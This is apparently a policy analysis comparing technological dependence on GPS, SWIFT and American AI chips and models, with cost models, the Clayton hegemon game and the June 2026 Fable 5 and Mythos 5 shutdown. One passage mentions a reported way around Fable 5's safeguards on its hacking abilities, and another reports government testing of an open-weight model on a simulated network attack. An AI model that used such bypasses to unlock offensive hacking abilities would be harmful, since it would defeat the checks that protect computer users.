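| QZSS | Poor reception in cities | Barely feared | 8 from first launch (2010–2018) | – | Better reception | GPS |
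| British constellation | Loss of Galileo's encrypted signal | Actual, for that signal | Cancelled after 2 | £64m spent, £3–5bn estimated | Little that GPS and Galileo didn't provide | All satellite positioning |
| INSTEX | US sanctions on Iran, 2018 | Actual for Iranian banks | 1 (2019–2020) | – | Exports, saving the nuclear agreement | SWIFT and the dollar |

Almost every government in the table feared a cut-off, so fear alone can't explain why only some built complete systems. Losing access doesn't explain it either. Britain lost a signal its forces had planned to use and built nothing, whereas Europe, Russia and China launched global constellations while they could still use GPS.

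The number of other suppliers fits the outcomes better. GPS was the only complete constellation when Europe approved Galileo in 2002, but four global systems were in service by the time Britain gave up its plans in 2020. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, similarly defines exposure by how many independent channels a country has for each resource it needs, and how much of its access runs through channels that one outsider controls. The paper argues that no single response to dependence is rational for every state, because leverage depends on a country's position.

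Most governments took a decade or more to build a satellite constellation, so they had to guess how their supplier would behave ten years later when deciding whether to start. Russia, however, set up a domestic payment messaging network within a year, so it could wait until European politicians were openly discussing disconnecting it from SWIFT.

### A rule for deciding

A rough rule makes these considerations easier to compare. It is a simplification made for this comparison, not a result from the literature. A state builds its own system if:

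pL + B > C + Q

Here p is the chance of a cut-off during the system's lifetime, and L is what the cut-off would cost a state that had no alternative. B is the value of the system's other benefits at home, C is its cost, and Q is what users lose if the home system is worse than the foreign one. The chance of a cut-off at which building just pays for itself is:

p = (C + Q − B) / L

For Galileo, C is €3 billion, about what the European Commission expected in 1999. Q is zero because Europeans could keep using GPS alongside Galileo. This example assumes that a cut-off would cost €8 billion. If Galileo had no other benefits, Europe should have built it only if the chance of a cut-off was above 37.5% (3/8). Few Europeans thought an ally was that likely to cut them off. If Galileo had other benefits worth €2 billion, the break-even chance would fall to 12.5% (1/8).

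If its benefits exceeded €3 billion, Galileo would have been worth building even if Europe had trusted Washington completely. The Commission forecast benefits of about €80 billion, so by its own figures the risk of a cut-off was irrelevant to the decision. Anyone who distrusts that forecast, as Hein does, has to use the risk of a cut-off to justify whatever part of the cost the benefits don't cover. The actual cost makes this harder, because the EU budgeted about €10.4 billion for satellite navigation between 2007 and 2020. Even a certain cut-off costing €8 billion would not have justified that spending unless Galileo also brought at least €2.4 billion in other benefits.

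The €8 billion loss is an assumption, and estimates of such losses vary widely. The Dutch estimate of €220 million for a two-day GPS failure covered only European transport, and at that rate a failure would have to last about ten weeks to cost €8 billion. The later British estimate was £1 billion a day for Britain alone. Because the two estimates cover different activities, comparing them doesn't reveal how much dependence grew between them, but a government could choose whichever one supported the decision it preferred.

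The rule fits Britain's decision well. If a British constellation cost £4 billion, a month without satellite navigation cost £30 billion, and the system had no other benefits, the break-even chance of every foreign supplier withdrawing its signals from Britain for a month would be about 13%. The actual chance seems far lower.

### What an offer of access changes

An offer of better access raises Q, because users who switch to the home system give up a better service. It also raises L, because transport, banks and industry rely more on a service as it improves. It lowers p only if the dependent government believes the supplier will keep its promise.

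The example below uses invented figures, in billions of euros, with C at 3 and B at 2 throughout.

| Situation | p | L | Q | pL + B | C + Q | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 15% | 8 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 | Yes |
| Offer, somewhat more dependence | 15% | 12 | 1 | 3.8 | 4 | No |
| Offer, much more dependence | 15% | 20 | 1 | 5.0 | 4 | Yes |
| Offer, much more dependence, promise believed | 5% | 20 | 1 | 3.0 | 4 | No |

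If p stays the same, an offer discourages a state from building its own system only when Q rises by more than p times the rise in L. Because users notice better quality at once but dependence builds up over years, the same offer can delay a programme at first and strengthen the case for it later.

A state can build its own navigation system without losing GPS, because receivers can use both. This helps explain why Europe, Russia and India still built their own systems after GPS signals became more accurate in May 2000. In the 1980s, when China was poor and had no navigation satellites, free access to GPS was a stronger argument against spending money on a Chinese system.

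Good access to the foreign service also kept users away from the new systems after governments had built them, so Russia and China resorted to mandates and subsidies. Access limited the use of the alternatives much more than their construction.

### How a dominant state gets its power

Clayton and colleagues model the same problem as a game between one dominant state, which they call the hegemon, and many dependent ones. Slides by Maggiori (2026), one of the three economists, listed the paper as still under revision for a journal in March 2026. Their main example is financial services, and the game goes as follows:

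1. Each government sets taxes and subsidies that steer its banks towards the dominant state's service or a home one. It can't change them later.
2. The dominant state makes each foreign bank a take-it-or-leave-it demand and threatens to cut it off if it refuses. The demand might be for money, a political concession or less use of the home service.
3. The banks accept or refuse, and business goes ahead.

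A bank accepts if:

V − T ≥ V°

V is what a firm's business is worth with access, V° is what it is worth without access, and T is the cost to the firm of meeting the dominant state's demand. If a bank is worth 100 with access and 80 without, the dominant state can demand up to 20, and that gap is its power over the bank. In the model, the dominant state takes the whole gap, so the bank ends up with 80 whether it complies or loses access.

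The dominant state can widen the gap by improving its own service or by keeping the alternatives poor. A payment network does both as it attracts more members. The dominant state may even subsidise access to make other countries dependent, so a dependent government can't take a low price as evidence of good intentions.

In the model, governments that want an alternative have to intervene. Each bank is too small to affect the system, so it ignores how using the foreign service keeps the home one weak. Russian banks behaved this way until sanctions and the central bank forced them to switch.

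Power rises steeply as the dominant state approaches full control of supply. Clayton and colleagues derive this from the price of a country's imports of a service. If the dominant state withdraws its share, the cost of getting the same service from the remaining foreign suppliers is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of those imports that the dominant state controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is higher when buyers can more easily replace one foreign supplier with another. The paper uses 1.78 for finance and 6 for everything else. If the dominant state controls 85% of financial services, 1/(1 − 0.85) is 6.67, and raising this to the power of 1/0.78 gives 11.4.

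| Share controlled | Finance (σ = 1.78) | Other goods and services (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.15 times |
| 85% | 11.4 times | 1.46 times |
| 95% | 46.6 times | 1.82 times |

If other suppliers can raise their share from 5% to 15%, the multiple for finance falls by three quarters. A dependent state can therefore gain a lot of protection from an alternative with a small market share. Applying this to China, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that the United States would lose the most power as Chinese financial services grew from 1% to 10% of the market, and less with each further gain.

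The multiples exaggerate the damage, because a country can also fall back on its own banks. The paper's full measure of power accounts for this and for the small share of a country's spending that goes to finance. On average, countries spend 5% of their total on finance and buy 17% of that abroad. At these averages, losing access costs producers about 14% of their profits if the dominant state controls 95% of financial imports, and about 9% if it controls 85%. A drop in control from 95% to 85% still reduces the dominant state's power considerably, but by about two fifths instead of three quarters.

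The results also depend heavily on σ, which economists find hard to estimate. If σ were 3 for finance, the multiples at 85% and 95% would be only 2.6 and 4.5.

Much of American financial power depends on allies. The United States supplies an average of 22% of the financial services that countries import, but together with its allies it supplies 78%. By the formula, the cost of imported finance would rise by about 40% if the United States acted alone, and sevenfold if its allies joined. This fits the history of SWIFT, where the large disconnections of Iranian and Russian banks followed European decisions.

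Russia is the paper's main example of a successful defence. The American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% before 2014 to about 84%, and Russia also bought fewer financial services from abroad. Clayton and colleagues estimate that these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and suggest that this may help explain why the 2022 sanctions had a limited effect.

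The evidence for this is weak. The paper's appendix compares several sets of figures, including one in which the coalition's share hardly changed, and calls the evidence inconclusive. An article by the same authors for general readers states the claim much more firmly. The history of Russian payments supports the claim only for domestic business, since companies improvised many of the arrangements for foreign trade after the invasion.

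### Why separate defences can leave everyone worse off

In the simplest version of the model, each government's best defence is to keep its banks off the global service altogether and subsidise a domestic one. It loses nothing by leaving, because the dominant state would have taken the whole gain from access. The domestic service also improves as more banks use it.

But every country that leaves makes the global service less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". By the end, the dominant state has lost all its power, and every country is worse off than if nobody had threatened anyone. A planner acting for the whole world would subsidise the global service. Clayton and colleagues describe complete separation as an extreme result, and their more general model produces only a tendency towards it.

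They also argue that a dependent country can defend itself more cheaply by finding second suppliers for a few critical services and leaving the rest of its trade alone. This can provide much of the available security because a supplier's power rises so steeply as it nears full control of a service.

Navigation doesn't fit the doom loop, because GPS works equally well however many people use it. Europe and China improved navigation for everyone, including Americans, by building their own constellations, though this meant paying for several systems that do much the same job. The new constellations also gave later states less reason to build their own, because GPS was no longer the only supplier.

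Payment networks are closer to what the model describes, but they have not yet unravelled, and even CIPS still relies heavily on SWIFT.

Javier Bianchi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, adds a possible drawback of weakening the dominant state. In comments published with a 2024 version of the paper by Clayton and colleagues, he points out that such a state can also use its power to enforce contracts around the world, which makes more trade possible. It is therefore unclear whether other countries gain or lose from its dominance.

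### When a promise is worth believing

The dominant state in the model can do better by limiting its own demands. If it binds itself to take only 5% of what a bank is worth with access, then in the earlier example it takes 5 and leaves the bank 95, well above the 80 the bank could earn without access. The bank's government now has a reason to allow the foreign service, and the dominant state gets 5 rather than the zero it would get if the government blocked the service. Its share must be above zero for it to gain anything, but low enough that other countries don't leave.

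The form of the dominant state's promise also affects whether a dependent state builds its own system. In the 2024 version, the dominant state promised to take only a fraction of the gap between V and V°, so a dependent country could still pay less by improving its alternative. In the 2026 version, it takes a fraction of V, so the payment no longer depends on how badly the country needs access, and the government has less reason to build an alternative just to get better terms.

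In the model, the dominant state keeps its promise, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. Clayton and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization help by binding powerful states to rules, and that other countries will build defences if they see those rules weakening. But a state that dominates a service may be powerful enough to ignore these organisations, so its membership doesn't guarantee that it will keep its promise.

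The American record on GPS is better than its critics suggest. Washington ended selective availability at the earliest date it had promised, and later ordered satellites without the feature, which made the promise much harder to reverse than a statement would have. But it kept the ability to jam the signal in a war zone and never promised not to do so.

SWIFT's assurances were less reliable. In 2014 it said that it would not disconnect anyone because of political pressure, but in 2018 it suspended Iranian banks after American warnings.

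Part of the difference is how much a supplier would hurt itself by breaking its promise. If the United States degraded GPS worldwide, it would harm its own airlines and telephone networks, so other countries have some reason to believe that it won't. A promise is harder to believe when the supplier can exclude one user with little harm to itself, as SWIFT can. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), access to frontier AI models has the same weakness, because it can be revoked and then restored only to favoured countries.

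If a dependent state shared control of the system, it could veto a cut-off and would have less need to trust the provider. But the United States refused to share control of GPS with Europe in 1998.

A rival is harder to reassure than an ally. China's and Russia's armed forces would most need satellite navigation in a war with the United States. No American assurance covers that case, so promises about peacetime service could not reduce the risk of the cut-off that mattered most to them.

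### What neither approach explains

The Soviet Union approved GLONASS before the first GPS satellite flew. It depended on no foreign system, so p and L were both zero, and there was no dominant supplier to threaten it, as there is in the economists' model. It wanted accurate missiles because the United States was acquiring them. One can add military parity to B, along with the prestige that Europeans and Russians attached to their constellations. But nobody can measure these benefits independently, so the rule can justify any system after the fact if B is set high enough.

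Clayton and colleagues face a similar difficulty. Their general model lets governments value political and military aims as well as income, but it takes those aims as given. They also estimate power from what countries spend on imports, so their estimates can't measure dependence on GPS signals, which are free.

Neither approach accounts well for timing. The rule compares total costs with total benefits, but a finance ministry has to find the money in a particular year. Russia rebuilt GLONASS and China expanded BeiDou once they could afford to. Because their budgets were growing, a change in either country's fear of a cut-off would be hard to detect.

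The rule also assumes that the new system would prevent the whole loss. A more realistic version would multiply pL by the share of the loss the new system could prevent. That share was close to zero for INSTEX, while for SPFS it was high inside Russia and low abroad.

Finally, a state has to keep choosing to fund its own system. India built NavIC even though it had access to GPS, but that access made neglecting NavIC much less harmful.

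## How China and US allies reacted when American AI was offered or withdrawn

In 2025 and 2026 the United States offered China better AI chips, and in June 2026 it abruptly withdrew two of the most capable American AI models from everyone, including allies. China's government kept most of the chips out, although Chinese companies wanted them. The allies got the more widely used model back within three weeks. They asked the United States for a guarantee against another cut-off but did not get one.

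### From a ban to a licence

Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too.

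Nvidia then made the H20, a still weaker chip for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of the revenue from H20 sales to China.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to review each application for such exports instead of presuming that it would refuse. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, shipments to China could not exceed half of what the supplier shipped to customers in the United States, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff on those that passed through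 the United States. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

American officials defended the sales partly as a way to keep China using American technology. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American companies out would help their Chinese competitors, mainly Huawei, an electronics company that designs its own AI chips.

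### Why the chips stayed in Hong Kong

Two weeks after Lutnick's remark, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it, and they also discouraged purchases of the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Beijing wanted to push demand towards Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than any of them.

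H200 exports to China were still minimal in July 2026, according to testimony. That month, the technology publication The Information reported that China had partly changed its policy, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* recounts. Chinese officials had told companies that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, and Beijing wanted companies to run their trained models on Chinese chips first.

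Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval.

These figures are hard to reconcile. According to CNA, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s in late October, roughly triple the price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to roughly $37,500 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, a tenth of the reported stockpile. The stockpile may include chips that Nvidia had not yet counted as sales, or the two anonymous sources may have overstated its size.

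On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason. Beijing's refusal to let in large numbers of them would be enough to explain the decision, but the announcement also came a week after the departure of Huang, who had been the loudest advocate of sales to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, US authorities were investigating whether a woman with whom he had had an affair had helped Chinese intelligence. Washington had not changed its licensing policy for the H200.

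Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. The Indian Express reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a less powerful product that American rules allowed them to buy (*ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*). Orders from all Chinese customers exceeded 6 million, at least twice what Nvidia expected to produce for the whole world in 2027.

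Companies and the government therefore wanted different things, as in earlier cases. Chinese drivers bought GPS receivers while Beijing paid for BeiDou, and Russian banks kept using SWIFT for years after their central bank built a substitute.

### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

The argument for selling American chips to China rests mainly on the difficulty of switching. Engineers who write programs for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of their code. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, they have less reason to switch, and Huawei earns less money to improve its chips.

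But unlike a navigation signal or a messaging network, a chip keeps working after the supplier stops selling. China can keep training models for years on the chips it has already bought, even if Washington withholds the next shipment. Chip sales therefore give the United States less control than access to GPS or SWIFT does, and they directly help China's own AI programme.

Critics of the sales argue that China will fund its own chip industry no matter which chips it can buy, and the timing of its funding supports them. China funds the industry mainly through a national investment fund that covers the whole chip industry and has raised money in three rounds.

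| Date | American AI chips that China could buy | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Almost any | Started the fund with about 139 billion yuan |
| 2019 | Almost any, with restrictions on Huawei | Raised about 204 billion yuan more |
| May 2024 | Weakened models such as the H20 | Raised 344 billion yuan more |
| July–August 2025 | The H20 again, after a ban of about three months | Summoned Nvidia and discouraged purchases |
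| First half of 2026 | The H200, with a licence | Discouraged purchases |
| July 2026 | The H200, with a licence | Reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000 |
| November 2026 | The H200, until Nvidia stopped shipping | Still withheld approval for large imports |

China started the fund in 2014, before the 2022 controls, when it could buy almost any chip it wanted. It paid for an alternative despite having open access, and did not ease that effort after the offers of 2025 and 2026.

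Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that denial speeds up substitution. They write that three years of controls failed to open a lasting gap and may have forced China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. The fund partly supports this, since its third round, the only one after the controls, was as large as the first two combined, though China's economy had also grown. Huang said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He was lobbying against the restrictions, but The Indian Express also reports that Huawei gained market share.

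Graylin and Rosenwasser's best figures are for models rather than chips. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. They are popular largely because they are cheap, and their popularity doesn't show that China can replace Nvidia. DeepSeek, a well-known Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 export limits.

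Chinese chip production has grown more slowly than demand. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably risen since. But H200 server prices had tripled by October 2026, which shows that Chinese chips were still not meeting demand. Washington has increased demand for Chinese chips by withholding American ones, but its separate ban on chipmaking equipment has made it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand.

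These reactions are imperfect evidence of what a steady offer would do. China received the H200 offer after three years of restrictions and only months after Washington had banned the H20 and then lifted the ban. A government with that experience would expect another reversal. In the 1980s, by contrast, free access to GPS gave some Chinese leaders a reason to put off building their own system.

Washington also openly says it will sell China only older chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested the United States might sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. A country that wants to match the American frontier can't do so by buying older chips alone, so it would need to make its own even if it trusted the offer.

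Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. Renting creates a dependence more like that on SWIFT, because access ends when the data centre closes the account. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this by requiring suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

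The rule also requires licences to ship chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The rule gave Beijing new evidence for its policy of limiting reliance on American technology.

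### The shutdown of June 2026

While Washington was licensing chips for China, it cut off its allies from two AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

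Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, a software developer, wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Companies that used the models through other firms' cloud platforms also lost access. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

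Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with safeguards that block its strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic said officials had told it about a way around those safeguards, but that the letter gave no details. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had turned up only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Other reports described a more serious failure, which exposed abilities to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

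The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, which had otherwise gone only to approved American institutions. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 abroad with tighter safeguards, 19 days after the shutdown.

The directive was much less selective than a disconnection from SWIFT. It affected Americans and foreigners alike, as the old degradation of the civilian GPS signal did. A more selective version is possible if AI companies learn to check who their users are. The exemptions of 26 June already separated favoured users from the rest.

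Washington probably did not mean to put pressure on its allies. Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February over limits on the military use of its models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, calls the order a knee-jerk response that used the only tool available. He considers European fears overblown because the White House could coerce Europe, if it wanted to, without shutting down America's most profitable companies.

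The intention matters less to a hospital or bank that has lost a service. When the European Commission argued for Galileo in 1999, it worried about unreliable guarantees as well as deliberate denial. The directive confirmed similar worries about AI, because the US government had published no criteria for it and at first exempted no allies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain.

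Allies had some earlier warning in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would get preferential access to American AI chips, while other countries, some of them also allies, would face caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The rule offended governments in the middle tier, but under it each would at least have known what access to expect.

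### What allied governments did

French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The EU nevertheless joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains, in late June. France had initially blocked the move, but dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that membership would not oblige Europe to copy American export controls, such as those on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

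Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, made guaranteed access to American chips and models his main request when he went to Washington to sign, but he came home without any guarantees. Leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners". According to Reiners, the US government instead tightened its controls on frontier models further. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that it extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

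Most of the money that allied governments have committed to their own AI predates the directive.

| Programme | Date | Relation to the June directive |
|---|---|---|
| EU InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion | February 2025 | Earlier |
| British expansion of public computing, £2 billion | Part of a plan from January 2025 | Earlier |
| Investments by Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, £500 million | April 2026 | Earlier |
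| Open-weight British model, due in late 2026 | Under way by 9 June 2026 | Earlier |
| British AI hardware plan, £1.1 billion | June 2026 | Probably in preparation earlier |
| EU–Canada partnership | Still planned in October 2026 | Later |

These programmes show that Britain and the EU already wanted AI capacity of their own, so the June directive can't have been the original cause. The planned partnership with Canada is more clearly linked to it. Reiners describes the EU and Canada as looking for more bargaining power and for alternatives to American AI. The partnership was still a plan in mid-October, and he names no new programme for training a frontier model. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the directive had no effect, because governments need time to budget. Europe, for example, took three years after the Commission's 1999 paper to approve Galileo's development.

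Companies and one city government reacted faster, at least in their marketing. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised access without borders. A day later the city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model as carrying no risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was coincidence, but nobody trains a large model that quickly, so the directive can have affected only the timing and marketing of these releases.

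American officials have done little to calm their allies. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, dismissed Europe's plans for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive. Yet in a memorandum a week before the directive, the president had told America's security agencies to use AI models from several suppliers and to keep control of the systems they depend on, a policy close to what European governments say they want.

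### How far the comparison with GPS holds

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey compare the shutdown with the history of satellite navigation. They argue that the mere possibility of losing GPS led allies and rivals to spend tens of billions of dollars building Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, because assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI, since private firms own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their government.

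The navigation cases only partly support this. Fear of a cut-off did not prompt GLONASS, was only one of Europe's motives for building Galileo, and did not lead Britain to build its own constellation. Private ownership can also protect foreign users, because the AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and lose money when they cut customers off. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge this, but point out that the government's order in June overrode Anthropic's commercial interest.

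Their comparison also fails on what an ally could build instead. They conclude that states with little or no AI capability cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and that no country except the United States and China is credibly on its way to developing frontier models independently. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such models.

A cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for frontier training in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. In 1999 the European Commission expected Galileo to cost about as much, without adjusting for inflation. But chips fall behind within a few years, while navigation satellites work for ten years or more. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run that costs $100 million would cost about $4.3 billion three years later. Growth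 may be slowing because power, capital and data are running short, but the leading developers still have to reinvest continually.

Europe's plans are small by this standard. The EU wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Both projects also rely on foreign chips, so they would leave Europe exposed to American export controls at an earlier stage of the supply chain.

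Matching an existing AI model gets easier with time because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a developer needs only an eighth as much. But a model two years behind may be too weak to defend a country's computers against attackers who use newer models, whereas a navigation system that arrives 20 years late can still give positions as accurate as the original's.

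States that depend on foreign AI have a cheap fallback that they lacked with satellite navigation. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that doing this for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Open-weight models are also improving. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

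This fallback also depends on China and the United States. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future ones. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to the existing ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the models themselves rather than reach them through a hosting service. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a stored copy, but Kimi K3's developer recommends running that model on at least 64 AI chips, which most governments would have to buy from an American company.

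## Would offering a rival access to AI models delay or accelerate its own programme?

The United States could let China use American AI models without handing over the models themselves. In the version considered here, American developers would sell Chinese companies and government offices access to frontier models over the internet, through an API. The developers would keep the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, on servers in the United States. Customers could send questions or code and receive answers, but they could no longer use a model if its developer closed their accounts.

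Offering China access to AI models could slow its own programme by taking customers away from Chinese developers. It could also speed the programme up by alarming the Chinese government into spending more or by helping Chinese researchers with their work.

### Access so far

Officially, China has almost no access to American models. Beijing reviews AI models before release to control their content, and *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that it has approved no American ones. American developers also turn Chinese customers away. OpenAI never officially served China, but many developers there used its API until OpenAI began blocking them in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based.

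Chinese researchers and company experts have reached American models through overseas proxies that forward their requests and hide their origin. MacCarthy writes that the Chinese authorities tolerated this until recently. The authorities have now told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would let the United States monitor users. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

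Under these arrangements, Chinese developers have had much of the help that American models can offer while facing little competition from them. Their researchers could reach American models through a proxy, but a Chinese bank or factory that followed the rules had to buy a Chinese model. Offering official access would replace this leaky ban, so its effects should be measured against the ban rather than against having no access at all.

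Washington is moving towards tighter limits on rivals' access to AI. Congress and the administration are weighing export controls and licences to keep the most powerful models from strategic competitors, according to NCUSCR (2026), an American organisation that promotes dialogue with China. One bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to AI services in the cloud, according to *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026).

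The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies is mainly about renting chips, but it also covers some access to AI models. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that under the rule's explanatory text, a data centre may count as serving China if one of its customers trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule targets data centres in third countries, so it is unclear what it means for a model that runs in the United States. Officials will decide on licences case by case, but which factors they will consider is an open question, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

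The rule also scrapped a Biden-era control on the export of model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had never enforced that control.

### Proposals to share access

Several proposals would share American AI with other countries, though usually not with China. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues for renting out computing power in American or closely allied data centres instead of selling chips. The data centres' owners would check customers' identities, watch for prohibited uses such as very large training runs, and refuse service where necessary. Customers could also use American models without receiving the weights. The article counts Washington's ability to bar China altogether as an advantage.

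For governments that want data centres on their own soil, the article discusses an idea from Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser. American developers would run AI services in the partner country, with US government support, and would keep oversight of how customers used them. OpenAI already has a programme of this kind, called OpenAI for Countries.

MacCarthy's proposal includes China. A neutral body would set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. Authorised auditors would then test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, against those standards. The United States could bar cloud companies and download sites from hosting foreign open-weight models that had not passed. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one, and each country could then admit the other's models with less fear.

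Neither set of terms guarantees continued access, which mattered most in the navigation and payment cases. MacCarthy's tests would show whether a foreign model is safe to use, but not how long access will last. AI Frontiers presents the power to refuse a customer as a benefit, but a dependent government fears that power.

### Customers

OpenAI's withdrawal from China in 2024 gives some idea of how access affects demand for Chinese models. Three Chinese developers, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu, responded by offering free use of their models to programmers who switched. They gained potential customers because of the block, and OpenAI could compete for those customers again if it offered access.

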